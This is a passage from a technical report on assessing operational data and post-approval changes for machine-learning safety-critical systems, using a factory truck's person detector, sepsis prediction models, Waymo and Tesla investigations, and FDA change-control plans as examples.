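Maps and settings can be wrong from the moment somebody enters them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) lists accidents and incidents in which data may have been a cause, including one involving the torque calibration parameters of an A400M transport aircraft. Most of the cases do not involve machine learning, but the truck is equally vulnerable to data-entry errors, such as a speed limit of 8 km/h typed as 18.

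The system's own actions can also change its data. If the truck brakes hard whenever a person comes near, workers may learn to wait behind the racks until it has passed. The camera then records fewer people in the open and more who are half hidden and therefore harder to detect.

### Six categories of operational data

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues from organisations including Thales, Airbus and NASA's Ames Research Center sort operational data into six categories. Their example is a learned function for takeoff. Its operational design domain has two parameters, altitude (−1,300 to 15,000 feet) and speed (Mach 0 to Mach 0.4).

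The developers have too few recordings of takeoffs from below sea level, so they limit the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The model is part of a larger unit, the ML constituent, which also contains the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The constituent must still handle the full range of altitudes.

| Category | Takeoff example | The model | The monitor | The wider system |
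|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal: inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | Must also work on unseen data of this kind | Watches for drift and for regions of poor performance | Switches to another function if the model underperforms |
| Edge case: one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | Must respond correctly, perhaps after training on extra data | Watches for extreme values | Keeps the aircraft within its limits or takes over |
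| Corner case: several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet | Must respond correctly if the case can really occur | Watches for extreme values | Keeps the aircraft within its limits or takes over |
| Outlier: outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet | Must never receive it | Detects it and filters it out | Sends it to another function |
| Inlier: an error makes it look normal | A scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 | Must not train on it | Has great difficulty detecting it | Cross-checks against a different kind of sensor |
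| Novelty: looks normal because the ODD lacks a parameter | Takeoff in unusually warm air | Must not train on it | May detect it only if the output is out of range | Takes over if the output is out of range |

Some corner cases cannot occur. For example, Kaakai and colleagues treat the point representing an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet as an outlier, because no runway is that high.

The category of a data point depends on the level of the system at which it is assessed. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a legitimate corner case for the constituent that contains it, which should pass it to conventional software. An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the engineers would have to exclude them or extend the limit to about Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want engineers to review outliers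 found in service as well as filter them out.

Inliers and novelties are more troublesome because every value looks acceptable. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at the same airspeed has a lower Mach number. A model that receives only Mach number and altitude can't detect that the air is warm, and neither can a monitor that checks the same two values. In the example, the model treats Mach 0.3 as if it were Mach 0.225. The figures are illustrative, since weather never changes the speed of sound that much.

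Both problems could affect the truck. The wrong distances from its tilted camera are inliers, but comparing them with the laser scanner's distances could expose the error. New LED lamps that flicker at nearly the camera's frame rate might introduce a novelty. If the ODD specifies brightness but not flicker, the lamps meet the specification and still leave dark bands across the images.

The categories are useful prompts, but support for them so far is mainly agreement within an industry committee and trial applications such as collision avoidance. Kaakai and colleagues have not proved that the categories cover every input a system could receive.

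### Monitoring a model step by step

A monitoring programme for the truck could work as follows.

1. Log the model's outputs, the truck's actions, and the versions of the model, map, settings and camera calibration. At ten frames a second, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 images, so the team might keep a random sample and the seconds around each hard stop. Without the random sample it would rarely see the people the detector missed, because a miss causes no stop.
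2. Choose reference data, such as the test set or the first month of accepted operation.
3. Condense each record into a few numbers, because a direct comparison of millions of pixels is impractical.
4. Use a statistical test to compare a recent period with the reference data.
5. Look for the cause of any difference and measure performance on newly labelled examples.
6. Decide what to do, for example lower the speed limit during the investigation. Retraining is itself a change that needs analysis.

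The railway paper *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also considers it feasible to detect inputs that differ from the ODD and the training data.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested such a monitor on past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitored model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. For step 3, the researchers used the outputs of a classifier trained on the reference data. For step 4, they used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on how similar pairs of records are:

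MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If both sets come from the same source, records from different sets are about as similar as records from the same set, and the result is close to zero. A statistical test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The researchers repeated the comparison daily over a 14-day window, partly because the average patient stayed just under two weeks.

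Comparing all the pandemic data with the pre-pandemic data showed no shift, but a moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. A longer window includes more cases but can dilute a short disturbance.

### A shift is not the same as a loss of performance

A monitor of this kind detects only changes in the data. It therefore needs no labels, but it also can't show whether the model has become less accurate. If the factory repaints its racks, every image changes, but the detector may find people just as well. If the truck moves to a brighter hall, the detector may even become more accurate.

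With enough data, a test will also detect differences that hardly matter. Suppose 5.0% of the reference frames contain a person and 5.2% of the new ones do. With 100,000 independent frames in each set, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A team that tests daily at that level should expect about 18 false alarms a year when nothing has changed.

The opposite error, missing a change that matters, is more dangerous. If the proportion of people who are crouching rose from 1% to 2%, with 1,000 people in each set, the difference would usually not be significant under the same test, even though the group the detector misses most often had doubled. Misses are also hard to find in the outputs, because the output for a frame in which the detector misses somebody looks like the output for an empty aisle. A cue can also lose its meaning without making the images look unusual,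 as with the yellow vests on hooks.

The Toronto results show that intuition can be wrong about which changes matter. Two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift. It did detect shifts at another hospital when the number of blood tests for suspected heart failure (BNP) and blood clots (D-dimer) changed. An analyst with a list of equipment changes would have worried about the troponin upgrade and probably overlooked the change in test orders.

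After the BNP shift, performance fell sharply for some diagnostic groups. Subasri and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, the AUROC fell by 0.26. Some of the groups were small, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but the drops are a good reason to monitor subgroups separately.

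### Delayed, missing and altered labels

To measure a model's performance directly, a team needs the correct answers, which may arrive late. For example, a team cannot fully score a model that predicts 30-day survival until 30 days have passed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well the same model predicts five-day survival, as an early warning. This works only as long as the five-day result remains a good guide to the 30-day result.

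Most of the truck's operational data never get labelled. If the detector misses a worker who steps aside in time, nobody records the miss. The team could check the detector against the laser scanner. If the scanner finds 200 people in front of the truck and the detector missed six of them, the estimated miss rate is 3%. But this calculation would omit anyone lying below the scanner's beam, so the estimate is least reliable for one of the worst hazards.

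Labels can also change because the model worked. Suppose a hospital model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 from deteriorating. Only 20 alerts then appear correct, so the model's precision seems to have fallen from 40% to 20%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction for this:

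true precision = observed precision − (model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration ÷ share of patients with alerts)

In the example, the model lowered the overall rate by 20 in 1,000, so its effect is −0.02. The true precision is 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40.

In the simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, while the observed precision could be wrong by about 65%. Estimating the model's effect in a real hospital is difficult because it requires knowing how well the treatment works and accounting for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which nobody can fully verify. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient. Hospitals could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients, but this becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of normal care.

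A system can also make its own predictions come true. If a model predicts that certain patients won't survive an operation, surgeons may decline to operate, and the patients may die of the untreated disease. The prediction then looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. A stable or falling score is therefore not enough to show whether a system is safe or has failed.

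### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital-record software, released a model in 2018 that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

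Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis in the labels. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Another part may have come from the inputs. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the orders carried doctors' judgement into the data. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that used only data from before patients with sepsis received tests or treatment. With those data, the model did no better than chance.

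According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

COVID-19 then changed the incoming data at many hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, while the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The proportion of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the proportion to only 14%.

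Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. The increase in alerts is well documented, but the researchers did not measure accuracy, so the additional alerts could have been correct. The hospital still had a good reason to pause them, because staff can't respond properly to more warnings than they have time to read.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. In the table, the alert threshold is the score at which the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

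| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of model. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, its alerts would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

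The comparison leaves out some difficult patients. In the first hour, the model gives unreliable scores to patients without a blood count, so the researchers excluded those who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The improvement also can't be attributed to any one change, because Epic changed the model and addressed several earlier problems when it introduced local training.

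Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of a sepsis prediction model on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham without showing doctors the scores, so the model could not influence treatment. For the same patients, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis supplied the labels. For the definition used in training, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactic acid test, a common early step when a doctor suspects sepsis. Weekly checks found no decline during the study, which lasted less than six months.

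TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a pooled analysis in which the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had examined its first-generation models. The 2026 results support that reply, but also the researchers' advice that each hospital should test the model on its own patients.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

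In Austin, Texas, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December. By late January, its taxis had committed at least four more violations, according to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

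The National Transportation Safety Board, a US accident investigator, has published preliminary findings on one of these events. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

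The assistant's wrong answer was part of the operational data. A team that analysed only camera images and maps would not have considered it. The findings don't explain why the car needed help or why the assistant gave that answer, and they provide no basis for blaming the training data.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened a review in November 2026 of the recall covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the known incidents occurred after the software update, according to the NHTSA filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

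The majority shows that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not whether the problem became more or less common. Measuring that change would require the number of stopped buses the cars met before and after the update. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week without a collision and do better than human drivers. Checking the comparison would require the number of stopped buses met by both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

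### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), behaves when camera visibility is poor. It opened the investigation after companies reported collisions in reduced visibility under mandatory crash-reporting rules, and initially covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2024). In March 2026, it moved to a more thorough engineering analysis (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation centers on whether FSD can detect that visibility has deteriorated and alert the driver in time.

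Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents that may be related, including one fatal crash and two crashes with injuries, and six more under review. The conditions of concern include glare and dust. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and introduced its system for detecting degraded visibility as part of that change. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and described the investigation as continuing.

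NHTSA has not established a cause. A crash in glare could involve a failure in the images, the model, the monitor, the alert or the driver's response, and the published documents do not identify which failed. A data impact analysis should therefore cover the monitor as well as the model. On the truck, a program that checks the lens using the camera's own images might miss an even film of dust. Comparing those images with the laser scanner's data would be a more independent check.

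### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Engineers normally write the ODD first and then collect data to match. If a system is already in use without a complete ODD, they could try to reconstruct one from its records. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this from the German Aerospace Center.

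Each recorded condition becomes a point, with coordinates such as speed and altitude. The method surrounds the point with a smooth bump, whose height falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. A new condition x gets a value αᵢ(x) from each bump, and the method combines them:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If a condition is one bump-width from one recorded point and two from another, its values for the two points are about 0.61 and 0.14, which combine to about 0.66. The condition counts as inside the ODD if the combined value reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-out recorded conditions, for example so that only about 10% of them fall outside the ODD. They can also mark known unsafe conditions, and the method narrows nearby bumps until those conditions fall outside.

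Christensen and colleagues tried the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODDs they knew. With the 10% setting, over 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because large regions of the true ODD were missing from the recorded data.

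The method wrongly includes fewer conditions than a simpler approach, which draws a convex hull (the smallest shape without dents) around all the points. When the researchers removed a region from the records, the convex hull wrongly included 55% of the test conditions in that region. The new method included 4%, or 0.6% after they marked the region as outside.

An ODD derived in this way has the same gaps as its data. If the truck's operators avoid the dim end of the hall, the derived ODD excludes that area, even if the truck could work there safely. The reverse error, including unsafe operation, is worse. If the truck has passed a blind corner at full speed every day without meeting anybody, the method treats this as normal operation. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not regard a derived ODD as proof of safety.

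The method seems most useful for comparing the experts' ODD with the operational records. The team needs more evidence about conditions that the experts included but the records lack, and someone should investigate how the truck came to operate in any recorded condition that the experts left out.

### What field evidence can and cannot show

Field data show how often conditions occur in operation and how people respond to a system. Controlled experiments exclude the interactions that produce many incidents. For example, experiments on the training images would not have detected a remote assistant's wrong answer or a change in the blood tests doctors order.

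In the field, several things usually change at once, so their effects are hard to separate, a problem called confounding. If the factory updates the detector in the same week that it installs brighter lamps, either change might have caused a fall in emergency stops. The team could avoid this by updating half of the trucks first and comparing them with the rest under the same lamps.

Severe events are also too rare to measure quickly. Suppose 50 trucks each run for 4,000 hours in a year, or 200,000 hours in total, and injure nobody. By the rule of three, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3 in 200,000 hours, or one in about 67,000. The fleet would need about 15 such years, with no injuries and no major change to the trucks or their surroundings, to support a claim of less than one injury per million hours. Near misses provide information sooner, but they are useful only if they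 have the same causes as injuries.

Reports are also selective. The Austin violations were discovered in a district whose buses carried cameras, so a city without bus cameras could have the same problem but no record of it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says NHTSA is concerned that Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes.

Many organisations don't systematically examine operational data. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation. If nobody is checking a system, the absence of reported failures is weak evidence that it is safe.

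Field data are often most valuable as the start of an experiment. If a truck brakes late for a worker wearing a hood, the developers can run a contrastive test by digitally removing the hood from the logged images and running the detector on them again. If the detector then finds the worker several frames earlier, the hood is a likely cause, and they can ask for images of more people in hoods.

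## Changes to data after approval

Suppose the truck starts braking late for workers in padded hoods after the factory has approved it. The developers add 2,000 images of hooded people to the training data and retrain the detector. The factory approved the old detector, so somebody has to work out how much of the old evidence still applies to the new one.

### Change impact analysis in conventional engineering

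For ordinary software, engineers use change impact analysis to work out which parts of a system a change could affect and which tests and analyses they must repeat. Many keep the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Traditionally, they check the safety case by hand after each change.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes automating part of the check. Each piece of evidence would carry a version number and an "input manifest", which lists the documents it came from and their versions. If a test report relied on version 1.0 of a design and the design is now at version 1.1, a program can mark the report as suspect. It can also follow longer chains. If a fault tree uses figures from an FMEA, and the FMEA uses a component's reliability from life testing, a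 new life test makes the reliability figure, the FMEA and the fault tree suspect.

Jaradat and Graydon's example is a system that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. The estimate matters for safety because the vehicle can lose its steering and brakes if the engine runs dry. The software has five threads, or tasks that share a processor. If engineers merge two of the threads, the manifest shows that an earlier check for endless loops used the old design, so they need to run it again. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tested the tool, but the example shows why this kind of analysis saves work in conventional software. A test of how an untouched thread converts units should remain valid, because that thread's code is the same.

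### Why one label can matter everywhere

For the truck's detector, the same method gives a correct but unhelpful answer. Every test report depends on the detector, and the detector depends on the training data. If the developers correct one label and retrain, every test result is out of date.

Developers cannot easily narrow down which outputs a data change will affect, because the network uses the same weights for every image. Correcting the box around a man on a ladder and retraining slightly changes the output for a woman beside a forklift. Most such changes are harmless. But if the detector reports a person only when its confidence exceeds 0.50, and its confidence for her falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the detector will miss her. The images near the threshold may have nothing in common with the corrected one. Retraining with a new random seed can have a similar effect, even if the data stay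 the same.

Changes to other data are easier to handle. A new aisle map changes the truck's route but not the detector's weights, so the developers can analyse it much as they would a change to ordinary software. They still have to check whether the new route goes anywhere the test data do not cover. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions more generally that evidence for one robot configuration or set of tasks may not hold after a material change.

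### A procedure for assessing a change

The analysis of a change can reuse most of the original data impact analysis. For the hooded workers, it might go as follows.

1. Describe the change, including anything that changed along with it. Besides the 2,000 images, there may be a new labelling contractor, a new random seed and a newer version of the training software.
2. Find the affected data requirements and hazards. The links in the data FMEA lead from hooded people to the hazard of driving on towards somebody. The cold store also brings conditions that the old requirements omit, such as frost on the lens.
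3. Identify the evidence that no longer holds. This includes all the detector's test results. Tests of the brake may still hold in the main hall but not in the cold store, where ice could lengthen the stopping distance.
4. Choose the tests. Running the new detector on stored images is cheap, so the team can repeat all of those tests. It should save new filming and trials with the truck for the most severe hazards.
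5. Compare the old and new versions case by case.
6. Approve the change, restrict it or reject it. A restriction might allow the new detector only in the cold store, at a lower speed.

In its 2026 guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club added a principle that requires all the other principles to hold through every change, reuse and redeployment. It also tells teams to consider incremental change, which matters because updates that each look too small to analyse can together produce a detector very unlike the approved one.

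### Comparing two versions

Suppose the developers run both detectors on the same 1,000 people, none of whom appeared in either one's training data. The old detector misses 20 and the new one misses 15, so the overall miss rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5%, which looks like an improvement.

| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds the person | 972 | 8 |
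| Old detector misses the person | 13 | 7 |

In this invented example, the old detector missed 20 people. The new one detects 13 of them but misses 8 people the old one detected, so it misses 15 in total (20 − 13 + 8). The average shows only the net gain of five. The truck used to brake for those eight people, who are now at risk. The next step is to identify them, and five of them are crouching.

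| | People | Old misses | Fixed | Added | New misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 40 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2.5% → 15% |
| Everyone else | 960 | 19 | 13 | 3 | 9 | 2.0% → 0.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 2.0% → 1.5% |

The change has made the truck better at detecting most people and apparently much worse at detecting people who crouch. Workers may also expect, from months of experience, that the truck will stop for them when they crouch beside a machine, and nothing about its appearance would warn them that this is no longer true.

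With so few cases, the overall improvement could be luck. If the two detectors were equally good overall, each of the 21 cases on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one, and the new detector would do at least this well about 19% of the time. All five changes among the crouching people were for the worse, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. This is stronger evidence, provided the team had decided beforehand to check crouching people, because a team that searches through enough subgroups afterwards will find one that looks bad.

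The sensible response is to test both detectors on many more crouching people, and to keep the old detector in the main hall until the results are available. The developers could also retrain on the old data with several new random seeds. If those detectors lose about as many people as the new one, the likely cause is retraining itself, not the new images. That would change the remedy but not the danger to a crouching worker.

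A detector that raises more false alarms will usually find more people too, so the developers should set both versions to about the same false-alarm rate before they compare misses. If they repeatedly choose versions by their scores on the same 1,000 people, those scores will gradually become too optimistic.

The comparison can continue in service if the truck runs both detectors but only the old one controls the brake. People then need to label only the images on which the two disagree, which here would be 21 instead of 1,000. They would not learn about the seven people whom both detectors miss. Alternatively, the truck could brake when either detector reports a person. It would then miss only those seven, but it would need more computing and probably make more false stops.

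### Finding invalid evidence with a query

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to search a safety case after a change. The researchers, from a Fraunhofer institute and Siemens, worked on an automated factory vehicle with a camera-based emergency brake, much like the truck in this report's examples. They were concerned that a safety case that was sound for one shop floor might not be sound for another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles.

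One method starts with a safety case arranged as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. Where possible, it turns each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula that a computer can evaluate. It also adds tags, such as "braking distance" or "false positive", and stores everything in a database. When something changes, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and the program highlights in red any evidence that has become invalid.

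One of the formulas covers false alarms, in which a vehicle stops for a person who is not there. The safety case treats these as a nuisance rather than a danger because it assumes that any vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance away and so can stop too.

Suppose the vehicles behind travel at 8 km/h, need 2 metres to stop and keep 3 metres away. The factory then buys vehicles that travel at 15 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same braking force they need 2 × (15 ÷ 8)² ≈ 7 metres. If they still keep 3 metres away, the assumption that they can stop in time is false. A search for "rear-agent" or "braking distance" would find this assumption, even though the detector and its training data have not changed. False alarms are now a hazard, so the data requirement for images of coats and sacks on the floor needs to be reviewed.

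If all the evidence remains valid after the change, the engineers update the stored values and close the task, perhaps after repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence fails, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. Some changes break the structure of the argument itself, and people have to rewrite it. Cheng and colleagues give the example of replacing a detector that draws boxes with one that classifies every pixel, which makes different kinds of mistake.

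The formulas cover only the effects that engineers write into them. In another example, the researchers use a formula to reason that a higher frame rate does not reduce safety, because it can only shorten the distance the vehicle travels before it reacts. The formula leaves out the shorter time available to process each image. Developers who switch to a smaller network to keep up have changed the detector. Similarly, a search by tag misses any assumption that nobody tagged. It can also be too broad, since a search for "detection" after retraining might highlight most of the tree.

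Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype and demonstrated it on an example tree. They did not measure how much time it saved or how much invalid evidence it missed, and they considered it best suited to early prototyping.

### Claims that can survive retraining

A safety case is easier to maintain if few of its claims depend on the particular model. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, designed one for automated driving with this property. For each dangerous situation, they multiply three limits:

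crash probability ≤ chance that the errors cause a crash × chance of a dangerous run of errors × how often the situation arises

They then split the middle term by conditions such as crowding, and relate each part to the detector's miss rate on single images. After retraining, the developers measure those miss rates again, and a program recalculates every claim that depends on them. The other claims depend on physics, traffic and weather, so they can usually stay as they are. They may not hold, however, if the vehicle's behaviour takes account of the detector's weaknesses. For example, if the factory truck avoids the dim end of the hall because its detector does badly there, it would go there more often with a better detector.

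In the case study, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a laser-based detector that works at ten frames a second. The tracking software loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and a further five frames without braking can cause a crash. A dangerous run therefore contains at least 14 misses, and the approach lasts at most 55 frames.

| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit used | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
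|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | about 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | about 1 in 490 |

Allowing for how common each scene is, the limit is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. The study assumes an approach every 500 metres, or 80 an hour, so this is one crash in 125 hours. The calculation is deliberately cautious, but it would not support a claim that the car is safe. Nearly nine-tenths of the limit comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector scored slightly better on them, because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty. An analyst could use this result to write a data requirement for more crowded test scenes.

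Under this structure, a modest change in the detector can also have a large effect. If retraining doubled the limit for uncrowded scenes from 6.7% to 13.4%, the chance of 14 misses would rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 83.

This calculation assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, and retraining could break that assumption without changing the miss rate. Suppose the new detector misses 1 car in 20 in every frame and always detects the rest. Its frame-level miss rate is 5%, well within the limit, but the chance of a dangerous run of misses is now 1 in 20. Salay and colleagues recognise that unusual cars may cause misses to cluster and want a separate formula for them. Developers should therefore check how the misses cluster after each retraining, as well as how many there are.

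Salay and colleagues tested one detector in one kind of situation and did not retrain it. The argument that most claims still hold after retraining is therefore based on the logic of the structure, not on experience of maintaining that structure through a series of updates.

Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes a later prototype that deals with changes to the operational design domain (ODD). It links each element of the operating environment to the safety requirements that depend on it, then uses shared concepts such as "Humans at Risk" to compare two environments. A warehouse worker and a pedestrian would both fall under that concept, so engineers who want to take a warehouse vehicle onto a public road can see which requirements to revisit. The institute reports trying its approaches in projects with car and machinery companies, but gives no figures for what the approaches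 found or missed.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer can instead describe specific future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, notes that a 2022 law explicitly gave the FDA the power to authorise such plans, although the agency had accepted some earlier.

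The current guidance for AI devices, as of December 2026, is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. It replaced an edition from December 2024 and recommends the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria, fixed in advance.
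- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's December 2024 edition gives more detail on what can go into a plan. For example, a manufacturer of software that examines skin lesions might plan to retrain it on new images from the same patient population, or to extend it to images from another make of camera. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA wants only a limited number of them, each specific enough to test. The plan also states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

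International regulators have described the impact assessment more fully. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, covers medical software of all kinds and sets no legal requirements. It suggests that manufacturers:

- compare the device with each change against the device without any changes;
- discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including the risks of updating a device already in use;
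- explain how the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective;
- consider how each change may affect the others;
- describe the combined effect of all the changes, where possible.

The forum also wants acceptance criteria to be quantitative, statistically sound, clinically meaningful and appropriate to the risk. An update that fails them should not go ahead. How much protection this gives depends largely on how the manufacturer writes the criteria. If the truck came under such a plan and the only criterion were "no more misses than the old version", the new detector would pass even though it misses crouching people whom the old one detected. A criterion for each severe subgroup would block that update, but only if the test set contained enough people from each subgroup.

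If each of five updates may raise the miss rate by 0.2 percentage points over the previous version, the rate can rise by one percentage point without any update failing its check. Comparing every version with the originally approved one prevents this. The FDA has a related rule for manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. They must compare the new device with the existing one as it was before any changes under the existing device's plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version.

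These plans shift work to the start of the process. IMDRF expects applications to take longer to prepare and to be harder to review, and some countries may not accept plans. The benefits it describes are mostly expected ones, and it gives no data on whether devices with plans have had fewer faults or better results for patients.

### Frequent retraining or a locked model

The case for frequent retraining is that it shortens the time people are exposed to a known fault. If the fault with hooded workers causes one near miss every 10,000 hours, the fleet of 50 trucks, which together run 200,000 hours a year, would have 20 near misses a year. Fixing the fault after one month, instead of waiting twelve for an annual review, would prevent about 18 of them.

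Retraining may also introduce a new fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that the new fault is as frequent as the old one and goes unnoticed for three months. Retraining would then add an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 near misses, so the prompt fix is worthwhile, and would be even if the new fault were 30 times as frequent. However, eleven further monthly updates with no known fault to fix would add about 5.5 near misses and prevent none. On these invented figures, the developers should retrain when they have a specific reason to, rather than every month.

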